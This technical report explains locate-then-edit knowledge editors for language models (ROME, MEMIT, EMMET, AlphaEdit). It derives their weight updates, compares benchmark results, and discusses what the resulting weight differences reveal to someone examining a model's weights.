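# Knowledge editors that protect existing knowledge, and the traces they leave in model weights

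## How an editor rewrites a fact, and what a comparison of weights can measure

Knowledge editing techniques change chosen facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama stores what it has learned in its weights, which are large matrices of numbers, and retraining them to correct one outdated answer takes far more computation than the correction justifies. The dominant approach, locate-then-edit, finds the few matrices that matter most for recalling a fact and adds a computed matrix to them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact at a time. Later that year, the same group's *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts at once.

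Edits can damage facts that nobody asked to change, and several later editors try to limit this damage. This report examines what the matrix they add looks like to somebody who inspects the weights. Subtracting the original weight matrix from the edited one gives this added matrix, called the weight difference, ΔW. An editor might leave every other answer intact and still leave an obvious mark in ΔW, so we can't infer from good protection whether an edit is easy to see in the weights.

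### The output matrix as a memory

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, its hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two components to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP has two matrices. The first expands the hidden state, and a nonlinear function turns the result into a vector k. The second, the output matrix W, multiplies k to give v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state.

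Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a memory of pairs, each with a key k and a value v. For example, GPT-2 XL continues the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In this view, the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value that W returns contains the subject's properties, including its city. An editor changes the city to Paris by keeping the key the same and changing the value that W returns for it.

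The mathematics comes from linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the stored keys are the columns of a matrix K, their values are the columns of V, and W fits these pairs with the least squared error, then W KKᵀ = VKᵀ. But W was trained to predict text, not fitted to these pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) restates the goal so that it no longer assumes a least-squares fit. It takes the old values to be whatever W returns now and requires the edited matrix to return nearly the same values.

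### Choosing the layer, the key and the value

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where to edit. They ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's tokens, which tended to make it miss the answer. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state to its clean value. If restoring a state brings the answer back, that state matters for recall. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs over ten consecutive layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits an MLP in the middle of the model, which is layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL.

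Tracing is a limited guide to where to edit. The last token isn't always the decisive one (for "Mitsubishi Electric" the first word mattered more), and a layer that matters for recall need not be the best layer to edit. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested 1,000 separate edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B and got the best scores at layer 1, counting from 0. Somebody searching a model for edits therefore cannot assume they are in the middle layers.

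Once the layer is fixed, the editor computes the key. It runs the model on short texts, each a random prefix followed by the subject, and averages the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token. It averages because the words before the subject shift the key a little. The number of prefixes is 50 in the ROME paper's main text and 20 in its appendix. Without prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

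To find the wanted value, the editor replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a free vector, then adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model answers "Paris". A second term in the objective penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a landmark. In ROME this takes at most 20 steps, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. The result is v\*, the value that W should return. The residual, r = v\* − Wk, is the difference between v\* and the value W returns now.

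### ROME's update

Many matrices would send k to v\*. ROME picks the one that disturbs the old memory least: it minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖², the squared error on the stored pairs, subject to Ŵk = v\*. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives Ŵ KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting the equation that W already satisfies leaves ΔW·KKᵀ = Λkᵀ. Write C for KKᵀ, solve for ΔW, and choose Λ so that ΔW·k = r. The update is

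ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The denominator, kᵀC⁻¹k, is a single number, so ΔW is the column r times the row kᵀC⁻¹, divided by that number. For any other key k′, the output changes by r times kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This change is small when k′ overlaps little with k after C⁻¹ reweights the directions.

C is the uncentred second-moment matrix of the preserved keys, which measures how strongly ordinary text uses each input direction and each pair of directions. Nobody has a list of what a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running Wikipedia articles through the model and collecting 100,000 keys, one for every token and not only for subject names. Inverting C requires at least as many independent keys as a key has entries. Gupta and colleagues point out that this means 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, and a sample of 100,000 easily supplies that many. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change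 ROME's update, because the constant cancels, so C can also stand for an average over the sample, E[kkᵀ].

### MEMIT's update, and the weight λ

MEMIT drops the exact constraint. With the keys of a batch of new facts stacked in K and their residuals in R (K now means the new keys, no longer the stored ones), it minimizes the sum of two errors, one on the old keys and one on the new facts. The same algebra leads to

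ΔW = R Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C is the average E[kkᵀ] and λ sets how much the old memory counts. One way to read λ: multiplying an average over keys by 15,000 gives the total that 15,000 typical keys would contribute, so at λ = 15,000 the old memory weighs as much as 15,000 stored keys while each new fact weighs as one. That is the value Meng and colleagues used for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters; for the larger GPT-NeoX they took 20,000. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, a paper on a related editor, gives 4,000 for a LLaMA model (*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, 2024).

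Raising λ protects existing knowledge better but makes edits less likely to succeed. In the MEMIT experiments, specificity and fluency rose steadily with λ while efficacy and generalization fell, and the combined score peaked near λ = 10,000. Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off on Llama-3-8B at the upper end of their sweep, where increasing λ from 50,000 to 1,000,000 raised the score on neighbouring facts from 73.2 to 87.6 percent but cut the share of successful edits from 97.7 to 33.2 percent.

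For a single fact, with one key k, MEMIT's update reduces to r kᵀC⁻¹ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k), which is ROME's update with λ added to the denominator. Given the same layer and residual, the two updates therefore differ only in scale. Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on single edits at a single layer, using a corrected version of ROME, and found nearly equal overall scores. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.57 and MEMIT scored 89.51, and on GPT-J both scored 92.34.

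MEMIT usually differs from other editors in that it spreads a fact over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It optimizes one target hidden state at the last of these layers, L, and caps the change at three quarters of the hidden state's original length. It then works upward from the lowest layer. At each layer l, it computes the remaining difference between the current state at L and the target, assigns 1/(L − l + 1) of that difference to the layer, applies the update and recomputes the activations. So layer 3 gets a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 all of the rest. Each layer has its own key, C and ΔW.

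A change made at layer 4 usually points in a different direction by the time it reaches layer 8, although the scheme assumes that the direction stays the same. In *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over 2,000 edits. The cosine between the change at layer 4 and its effect at layer 8 was only 0.34 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). For changes made at layer 7, it was 0.72. The early layers still help, since the angles stay below 90 degrees, but part of what they write goes in an unintended direction.

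An editor's update formula also doesn't determine whether the edit is spread across several layers. Gupta and colleagues present a version of ROME that spreads its edit, and they ran MEMIT on a single layer, where it handled batches of up to 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J. The number of edited layers is therefore better evidence of how an editor was configured than of which editor was used.

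ROME and MEMIT both already protect old knowledge through C. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write that neither has an explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. They give ROME's update as r kᵀ / (kᵀk) and MEMIT's as R Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹, with λ serving only to aid numerical stability. The original derivations contradict this. These formulas replace C with the identity matrix I, which treats all input directions as equally used and discards the information about ordinary text that both editors rely on. Later editors protect old knowledge in different ways. EMMET keeps C and fits a whole batch exactly, AlphaEdit confines the update to directions that preserved keys hardly use, and others trim the finished matrix or limit its size.

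### How researchers score an edit

Nearly all of this work uses the same two datasets. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each with a false fact to write into the model. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University changes from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also includes two paraphrases of the statement and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, in this case other organizations with headquarters in Ankara. False facts make a harder test because the unedited model gives them a low probability. The older zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) dataset has questions with true answers, such as the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service. Each comes with a rephrasing and one unrelated question.

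| Metric | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | On the editing prompt, the new answer is more probable than the true one | On the editing prompt, the new answer is the model's top prediction |
| Generalization | The same test on paraphrases | The same test on a paraphrase |
| Specificity | For neighbouring subjects, the true answer is still more probable than the new one | The top prediction on an unrelated question is correct |

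All three are percentages of cases, and papers often combine them into one score, their harmonic mean. Specificity needs the unedited model beside it. GPT-2 XL scores 78.1 on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects before any edit and 75.4 after a single ROME edit, so the loss is under three points and not the 25 that the second figure alone would suggest. On zsRE the specificity is 24.2 both before and after, and Meng and colleagues conclude that unrelated questions are too remote from the edit to register damage. (Suresh and Hariharan define specificity as the share of predictions that stay unchanged. But their unedited Llama-3-8B scores 89.48 on CounterFact, and a model compared with itself would score 100, so their code evidently applies the older test.)

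Editors also differ in how well they handle many edits. Meng and colleagues report that after 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, efficacy was 98.9 for MEMIT and 50.2 for ROME applied one fact after another. None of these metrics measures the weights, so an edit can have high specificity even with a large ΔW, if the change doesn't affect the model's outputs on the tested prompts.

### Reading a weight difference

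A toy case is enough to introduce the measurements. Let keys have three entries and values two, so that W has two rows and three columns. Let C be diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, which means that ordinary text uses the first input direction most. Take the key k = (2, 1, 0) and the residual r = (3, 4). Then C⁻¹k = (0.5, 1, 0), kᵀC⁻¹k = 2, and ROME's formula gives

```
ΔW =  0.75   1.5   0
      1      2     0
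```

Multiplying this matrix by k gives (3, 4), as required. The lower row is a multiple of the upper one, so the matrix has only one independent row, which means its rank is one. Its size, measured here by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), is about 2.80.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components at right angles to one another, whose strengths are its singular values. This ΔW has one nonzero singular value, again 2.80. If editing another fact added a component of strength 1 at right angles to the first, the rank would rise to two, the singular values would be 2.80 and 1, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) would be 2.97. Editing a batch of n facts gives a ΔW of rank at most n in each edited layer.

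The row space is the set of input directions to which a matrix responds. Here it is the line through (1, 2, 0), so the edit doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to that line, such as (0, 0, 1). The line does not run through k because C⁻¹ has turned it away from the direction that ordinary text uses most. The row side of an edit thus carries a trace of the subject, and the column side, r, carries the new answer.

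If the editor ignored C, it would produce r kᵀ / (kᵀk), which has a norm of about 2.24. This is smaller than the norm of ROME's matrix because r kᵀ / (kᵀk) has the lowest Frobenius norm of all matrices that send k to r. But it would move the output for the common key (1, 0, 0) by 2 units, while ROME's matrix moves it by 1.25. At least in this comparison, protecting old knowledge makes the weight difference larger.

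That bears on the first of three questions about the later editors, whether their ΔW is smaller than that of plain ROME or MEMIT for the same facts. The second is whether their ΔW is less distinctive in its singular values, with no small group of components standing out from the rest. The third is whether it is harder to attribute, which means inferring that an edit took place, which editor made it, and which subject it concerned.

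What an examiner can measure depends on which weights are available. If the examiner has the original model, as when someone has edited and republished an openly available one, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives ΔW for each layer, and the difference is zero in layers the editor didn't change. If the edited weights are stored in 16-bit precision, the difference also contains a little rounding error and no longer has a rank of exactly one, although one singular value should still dominate if the edit is large compared with the error.

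An examiner without the original matrix has only the sum W + ΔW. A trained matrix ordinarily has full rank, and adding a rank-one matrix rarely changes that, so counting independent rows usually doesn't reveal the edit. The edit may still leave a trace in how similar the rows are. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector, so adding the update can pull the rows of the edited matrix towards a common direction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) examines this similarity as a way to identify edited models. Reading the weights is white-box analysis, with or without the original. Someone who sees only output probabilities can make a gray-box comparison of two models but cannot measure ΔW.

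## Fitting new facts exactly: EMMET

ROME writes one fact exactly, and MEMIT writes thousands approximately. Gupta and colleagues derived both from a single goal, which they call the preservation-memorization objective. An editor should change the outputs for preserved keys as little as possible (preservation) while making the matrix return the wanted values for the new keys (memorization). Let K₀ hold the preserved keys, K the new keys and V the wanted values. The new facts can enter in two ways:

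```
equality constraint:    minimize  ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖²   subject to  ŴK = V
least-squares penalty:  minimize  λ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖ŴK − V‖²
```

ROME fits one new fact exactly, and MEMIT fits any number of new facts approximately. Gupta and colleagues developed EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers), the first method to fit a whole batch exactly. They suspected that MEMIT's approximate fit was partly why edited models lose other abilities, and that an exact fit might do less harm.

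### Deriving the update

The derivation follows ROME's, with one vector of Lagrange multipliers for each fact. Since Ŵ = W + ΔW, the preservation error is ‖ΔW·K₀‖² and the constraint becomes ΔW·K = R. The same steps as for ROME lead to ΔW = ΛKᵀC⁻¹, where C = K₀K₀ᵀ and the multipliers form the columns of Λ. Putting this into the constraint gives Λ(KᵀC⁻¹K) = R, which we can solve for Λ. The update is

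ΔW = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact, KᵀC⁻¹K is the single number kᵀC⁻¹k, and the formula is ROME's.

For n facts, G = KᵀC⁻¹K is an n-by-n matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ, which measures how much the keys of facts i and j overlap. If no two keys overlap, G is diagonal and EMMET's update is the sum of n separate ROME updates. Otherwise, writing one fact also shifts the outputs for keys that overlap with its own, and multiplying by G⁻¹ corrects for these shifts.

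### What EMMET shares with MEMIT

MEMIT's update, R Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹, looks different, but a short identity brings it into the same form. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)Kᵀ = KᵀC⁻¹(λC + KKᵀ)

Moving each bracket to the other side as an inverse turns MEMIT's update into

ΔW = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

MEMIT's update differs from EMMET's only by the λI term, so it approaches EMMET's as λ goes to zero. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same limit by letting the weight on the new facts grow without bound, which is equivalent because only its ratio to λ matters.

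In both formulas, the weight update is R times an invertible n-by-n matrix times KᵀC⁻¹. If the n keys are linearly independent and so are the n residuals, both updates have rank n, with a row space spanned by the vectors C⁻¹kᵢ and a column space spanned by the residuals. The equality constraint changes only the n-by-n matrix, which determines how the facts mix. An examiner therefore can't distinguish EMMET from MEMIT by rank or row space. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses that row space to recover edited subjects.

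This result is guaranteed only when the residuals are independent. More than 1,600 residuals in GPT-2 XL, or 4,096 in GPT-J, can't be independent, because a value has only that many entries. Above that size the rank stops growing, and the two row spaces may differ. The two editors must also start from the same K, R and C. When they spread an edit over several layers, this is guaranteed only at the lowest edited layer, since the keys and residuals higher up depend on the changes made below.

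Even C can vary between two people running the same editor. Meng and colleagues collected about 44 million keys per layer for MEMIT. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, found that EMMET scored almost the same on GPT-J with about 32,000 keys, twice the number of entries in a key. But C can differ even when the scores are similar, and a different C rotates the row space of the weight update.

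For the same keys and residuals, EMMET's exact fit disturbs the preserved outputs at least as much as MEMIT's update does. MEMIT's update minimizes the sum of the fitting error and λ times the preservation error. EMMET's fitting error is zero, so if its preservation error were also smaller than MEMIT's, its total would be below that minimum, which is impossible.

### When two keys are nearly parallel

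The cost of exactness is highest when a batch contains similar keys. Take C = I, so that the arithmetic stays short, and two keys about six degrees apart, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (1, 0.1). Suppose the facts need different changes, r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1). Then

```
G =  1   1        G⁻¹ =   101  −100        ΔW =  1  −10
     1   1.01            −100   100              0   10
```

This ΔW satisfies the constraint by sending k₁ to (1, 0) and k₂ to (0, 1), but its Frobenius norm is 14.2. If k₂ were (0, 1), at right angles to k₁, the norm would be 1.4. The two keys differ by only 0.1 in one direction, so the matrix has to amplify that difference strongly to separate their outputs. The size of the update also depends on the residuals. If both facts needed the change (1, 0), an update of norm 1 would be enough.

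The larger eigenvalue of G in this example is about 400 times the smaller one. Gupta and colleagues report that G is often ill-conditioned in practice, meaning this ratio is so large that inverting G greatly amplifies small numerical errors. They therefore add 0.1 to each diagonal entry of G, a value they chose after trying several batch sizes. In the example, this reduces the norm from 14.2 to 0.95, but the edit no longer works. The outputs become (0.50, 0.45) for k₁ and (0.45, 0.50) for k₂, so both are close to the average of the two answers.

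Real batches contain such keys. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, used MEMIT to write 100 invented facts about one person, John Smith, into a model, and compared the results with those for the same facts spread over 100 different subjects. Because the key comes from the subject, all the John Smith facts had the same key but needed different values. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT's success rate was 38 percent for the shared subject and 99 percent for different subjects. On GPT-J, the rates were 27 and 100 percent. Success also fell when keys were close but not identical, and it fell further the closer they were. Optimizing one joint value for all facts about a subject raised the shared-subject success rate to 71 percent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 51 percent on GPT-J.

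Dong and colleagues didn't test EMMET, but its formula has no solution for identical keys with different values, since a matrix can't return two outputs for one input. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking a batch for dependent keys and removing the corresponding facts. They ran their CounterFact experiments on a version without conflicting facts, so their scores are weak evidence about batches that change several facts about one subject.

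### How close the tested EMMET is to MEMIT

Adding 0.1 to the diagonal makes EMMET's formula identical to the rewritten MEMIT with λ = 0.1, if C has the same scale in both. The version that most people run therefore doesn't fit new facts exactly, and in some cases it couldn't. For example, keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a batch of 10,000 keys can't be linearly independent. G then has no inverse, and EMMET needs the added constant to produce any update.

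This also suggests a simpler explanation for why EMMET needs a larger preservation weight than MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues varied the weight and found that both editors reach the same best score, but EMMET does so at a larger weight, which they attribute to its stricter constraint. In exact EMMET, however, the weight cancels, as it does in ROME. With the 0.1 included, multiplying C by β gives the same update as MEMIT with λ = 0.1β, so EMMET would need ten times MEMIT's weight to produce the same matrix.

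As expected, EMMET and MEMIT score about the same. Gupta and colleagues tested both editors on CounterFact and zsRE with GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, in batches of 4 to 10,000 facts. They first edited a single layer (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in the other two), then spread the edits over five or six layers. The published curves nearly coincide, though on Llama-2-7B MEMIT was slightly ahead with one layer and EMMET with several.

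Gupta, Lu and colleagues later reported EMMET's CounterFact scores for one of these three models. Efficacy stayed above 99 percent from single edits up to batches of 1,024, while specificity varied between 65.6 and 74.2 percent without a steady decline. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) separately compared EMMET with MEMIT on GPT-J. EMMET had higher efficacy (59.6 against 55.0) but lower generalization (31.2 against 37.4) and specificity (2.3 against 3.5). The constraint may not be the cause of these differences, because EMMET edited only layer 5 in that comparison and MEMIT normally edits several layers.

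Yoon and colleagues came closest to testing exact EMMET. They tuned both editors on layer 1 of Llama-3-8B with batches of 1,024 CounterFact facts. For EMMET, they tried several values of a constant, evidently the term added to the diagonal, and zero gave the best result.

| Editor and setting | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET, constant 0 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 74.2 |
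| MEMIT, λ = 100 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MEMIT, λ = 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT, λ = 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

MEMIT with a small λ scores almost the same as exact EMMET, as expected from the limit. Fitting the new facts exactly lowers specificity by about 20 points compared with MEMIT at λ = 50,000. It doesn't raise efficacy either, because the constraint holds for the averaged key that the editor computed, and a real prompt produces a slightly different key.

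Parts of these sweeps look unreliable. The MEMIT rows for λ = 1 and λ = 10 are identical to the study's single-edit scores, so they were probably included by mistake. Raising EMMET's constant to 0.01 cut efficacy to 70.6 percent while specificity stayed at 52.6. No MEMIT setting in the sweep behaves like that, although algebraically some λ should produce the same update. Numerical error or a difference in the code is probably the cause.

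### Batch size, damage and growth

Yoon and colleagues mainly tested how best to write 4,096 facts. With either editor, larger single batches gave worse scores, especially on neighbouring facts. They then wrote all 4,096 facts as a sequence of smaller batches, and batches of 1,024 worked best for both editors. A single batch of 4,096 preserved neighbouring facts better but lost more on efficacy and generalization. They concluded that the field should stop aiming for ever larger batches.

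That was in 2024, and newer results from Liu and colleagues favour large batches. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single batch of 10,000 facts still worked, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit, writing one fact at a time, failed after about 2,000. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, since four steps of 1,024 facts accumulate far less error than 10,000 steps of one. Liu and colleagues also derive versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit that write facts one by one. If the keys and residuals stay fixed, these versions end with the same matrix as a single batch, so an examiner couldn't tell from the matrix whether the facts were written together or in sequence.

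EMMET damaged a model's other abilities about as much as MEMIT did when Gupta and colleagues applied batches of 256 edits to Llama-2-7B. They tested the model on four language tasks, including sentiment classification and paraphrase detection. They attribute the similar damage to the averaged key, which they consider too approximate for an exact fit to help. The added 0.1 is another plausible reason, because it makes the two editors nearly the same.

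Liu and colleagues provide the most direct data on how EMMET affects the size of the weights. They wrote 10,000 facts, one per step, and tracked the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices and the accuracy on sentiment classification. With editors that did not account for earlier edits, the norm grew quickly and accuracy collapsed within a few hundred steps. Including earlier keys in the protected set delayed this to thousands of steps, and the versions equivalent to a single batch were the most stable.

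The norm didn't rise at every step, and on GPT-J it swung widely. The update studied in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) shows how this can happen. With C = I, fitting a single fact exactly changes the squared norm of W by (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖², where v_old and v_new are the values before and after the edit, so the norm falls whenever the new value is shorter than the old one.

Liu and colleagues plot EMMET's curves without giving numbers, and with one fact per step their EMMET is ROME with a constant in the denominator. None of these studies compares the norm of ΔW after one EMMET batch with MEMIT's for the same facts. That comparison would show how much similar keys inflate an exact update in a real model.

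## Confining the update to a null space: AlphaEdit

MEMIT and EMMET penalize edits in input directions that ordinary text uses often, but they don't rule any direction out. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts edits to the null space, the input directions in which preserved keys have almost no component. If that component were exactly zero, the edited matrix would return the same output as before for every preserved key, however large the edit. The editor could then fit the new facts without trading them off against the old ones.

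### Building the projection matrix

AlphaEdit starts from the same matrix as ROME and MEMIT, C = K₀K₀ᵀ, where K₀ holds 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia. C is much smaller than K₀ but has the same null space. If a direction u satisfies Cu = 0, then uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = 0, so every sampled key is at right angles to u.

C is symmetric, so it has a set of orthonormal eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …. Each has an eigenvalue σᵢ, which measures how large the sampled keys' components are in that direction. Fang and colleagues discard the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 10⁻² and stack the others as the columns of a matrix Û. Multiplying a vector by the projection matrix P = ÛÛᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the retained directions. P is symmetric, and P² = P because projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once. Since P doesn't depend on the new facts, an editor computes it once for each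 layer and reuses it.

Because AlphaEdit uses a threshold, the scale of C matters, unlike in ROME. Averaging C over the 100,000 sampled keys divides every eigenvalue by 100,000, which can move many directions below the threshold. Published thresholds also differ. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026), a paper on a successor to AlphaEdit, gives 0.02 as the usual value. Two people running AlphaEdit on the same model can therefore get different null spaces.

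### Solving for the update

To keep the update inside the null space, Fang and colleagues write it as ΔW = DP, where D is a matrix that the editor is free to choose. They drop MEMIT's preservation term, which an exact null space would make redundant, and minimize

```
‖(W + DP)K − V‖²  +  ‖DP‖²  +  ‖DPKₚ‖²
  new facts          ridge      earlier edits
```

The ridge term penalizes large updates and keeps the solution stable. Kₚ holds the keys of facts written in earlier rounds, so the term for earlier edits penalizes changes to the outputs for those facts.

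Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ΔW(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I) = RKᵀP, where R again holds the residuals. The sequential update is therefore

ΔW = R KᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

The inverse always exists. The matrix KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP has no negative eigenvalues, and adding I raises each of them by one.

In a single batch on an unedited model, Kₚ is empty. The identity (I + KᵀPK)KᵀP = KᵀP(I + KKᵀP), which we can check by multiplying out, then turns the update into

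ΔW = R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP

This form ends in P, and P² = P, so multiplying it by P again changes nothing. In other words, ΔW = ΔW·P.

The same holds for sequential edits, although their formula doesn't end in P. If M = KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ, then (PM + I)P = P(MP + I), so P(MP + I)⁻¹ = (PM + I)⁻¹P, and the formula can be rewritten with P at the right-hand end. Each round's update therefore satisfies ΔW = ΔW·P, and so does the sum over any number of rounds, provided P stays the same.

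This identity follows from the algebra alone, so it holds for any threshold and would hold even if the edits failed or the null space protected nothing. Weights stored in 16-bit precision satisfy it only up to rounding error. BetaEdit recomputes P as edits accumulate, so each update satisfies the identity with that round's P, but the total update may not satisfy it with any single P.

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* shows that the projected keys Pkᵢ span the row space of ΔW for a single batch with independent keys and residuals.

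### A hard cut-off instead of gradual weighting

The single-batch form looks very similar to MEMIT's update, as rewritten in the discussion of EMMET:

```
MEMIT:      ΔW = R(λI + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹
AlphaEdit:  ΔW = R( I + KᵀP K)⁻¹KᵀP
```

P has taken the place of C⁻¹. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, but they weight them differently. C⁻¹ multiplies the component of a key along uᵢ by 1/σᵢ, while P multiplies it by 1 if σᵢ is below the threshold and by 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.01, four directions would get these weights:

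| Eigenvalue of C | Weight in C⁻¹ | Weight in P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.009 | 111 | 1 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 |

MEMIT treats the directions with eigenvalues 0.009 and 0.011 almost alike, whereas AlphaEdit writes freely in the first and not at all in the second. Below the threshold, AlphaEdit gives every direction the same weight, while MEMIT takes their differences into account. These differences can be large: the sampled keys use the direction with eigenvalue 0.009 ninety times as strongly as the one with 0.0001.

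We can apply this to the earlier toy case, with C = diag(4, 1, 1), k = (2, 1, 0) and r = (3, 4). If the threshold is 2, P removes the first direction and keeps the other two, so Pk = (0, 1, 0) and kᵀPk = 1. AlphaEdit's update is

```
ΔW =  0   1.5   0
      0   2     0
```

The output for the common key (1, 0, 0) no longer changes, whereas ROME's update moved it by 1.25 units. But the output for k changes by (1.5, 2), only half the wanted change of (3, 4). For a single fact, AlphaEdit produces a fraction kᵀPk / (1 + kᵀPk) of the wanted change, so it works well only if the key has a large component in the null space. Without the ridge term, the edit would produce the full change, but it would also move the output for the key (0, 1, 0) by 5 units, twice as far as ROME's update does.

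### Why the guarantee is only approximate

Fang and colleagues' proof that preserved outputs don't change holds for an exact null space. But Liu, Liu and Li point out that C typically has full rank, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector. *EvoEdit* (2025), which describes another successor, also justifies using a threshold by noting that singular values are rarely exactly zero.

With a threshold τ, the algebra gives a bound instead of a guarantee. Every direction in which AlphaEdit writes has an eigenvalue below τ, so

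‖ΔW·K₀‖² < τ‖ΔW‖²

If C is an average over the sampled keys, the left-hand side is the average squared change per key. At τ = 0.01, the typical change in a preserved output is then less than a tenth of the Frobenius norm of ΔW. The bound loosens as ΔW grows, so the protection depends on the size of the edit, whereas with an exact null space it would not.

Liu, Liu and Li measured this effect on Llama-3-8B over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits. They computed ‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖, the total change in the preserved outputs, which they call knowledge leakage. With AlphaEdit, leakage grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT, although the null space is meant to keep it at zero.

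The choice of sample also limits the guarantee. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the projector is approximate because it is computed from a finite sample of keys. The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Moir* (2026) tests AlphaEdit with C estimated either from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or from an alternative set of keys. On Qwen3, the WikiText version lost nearly all ability to solve school mathematics problems and write code, while the alternative version stayed close to the unedited model. An overall measure of preserved abilities was about 0.20 with WikiText and 0.60 with the alternative. On OLMo2 and Llama-3, the choice made little difference.

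Keys outside the sample have no protection unless they resemble keys inside it. After a single edit with key k, the output for another key k′ changes by r times kᵀPk′ / (1 + kᵀPk). This change is zero only if the projections of the two keys onto the null space are orthogonal. The key for a neighbouring fact, such as the location of another landmark in Seattle, may well overlap with the edited key in that space.

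An exact guarantee that covered all ordinary text would also make editing impossible. If the key for "Space Needle" had no component in the null space, Pk and ΔW would both be zero and the model would still answer "Seattle". AlphaEdit can change the answer only because that key has a component in directions where the sampled keys have almost none. Other subjects' keys probably have components in those directions too.

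### How large the null space is, and what it contributes

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined P for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that only a few dozen eigenvalues exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold. Keys in this model have 14,336 entries, so the null space has more than 14,200 dimensions, over 99 percent of the total. P is therefore close to the identity matrix.

If P were exactly the identity, AlphaEdit's single-batch update would be R Kᵀ(KKᵀ + I)⁻¹, which does not depend on ordinary text. Suresh and Hariharan give the same formula for MEMIT, apart from the weight on I. Their formula is wrong for MEMIT but nearly right for AlphaEdit on this model.

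The few dozen discarded directions are the ones that ordinary text uses most, so removing them could still provide useful protection. Yang and colleagues tested this by switching off the projector P while keeping the ridge weight the same. Across most of the range of ridge weights, efficacy, generalization and specificity were almost the same with and without P. Changing the ridge weight had a much larger effect. With P fixed, raising it from 10⁻⁵ to 10 sharply increased all three scores from a state of collapse.

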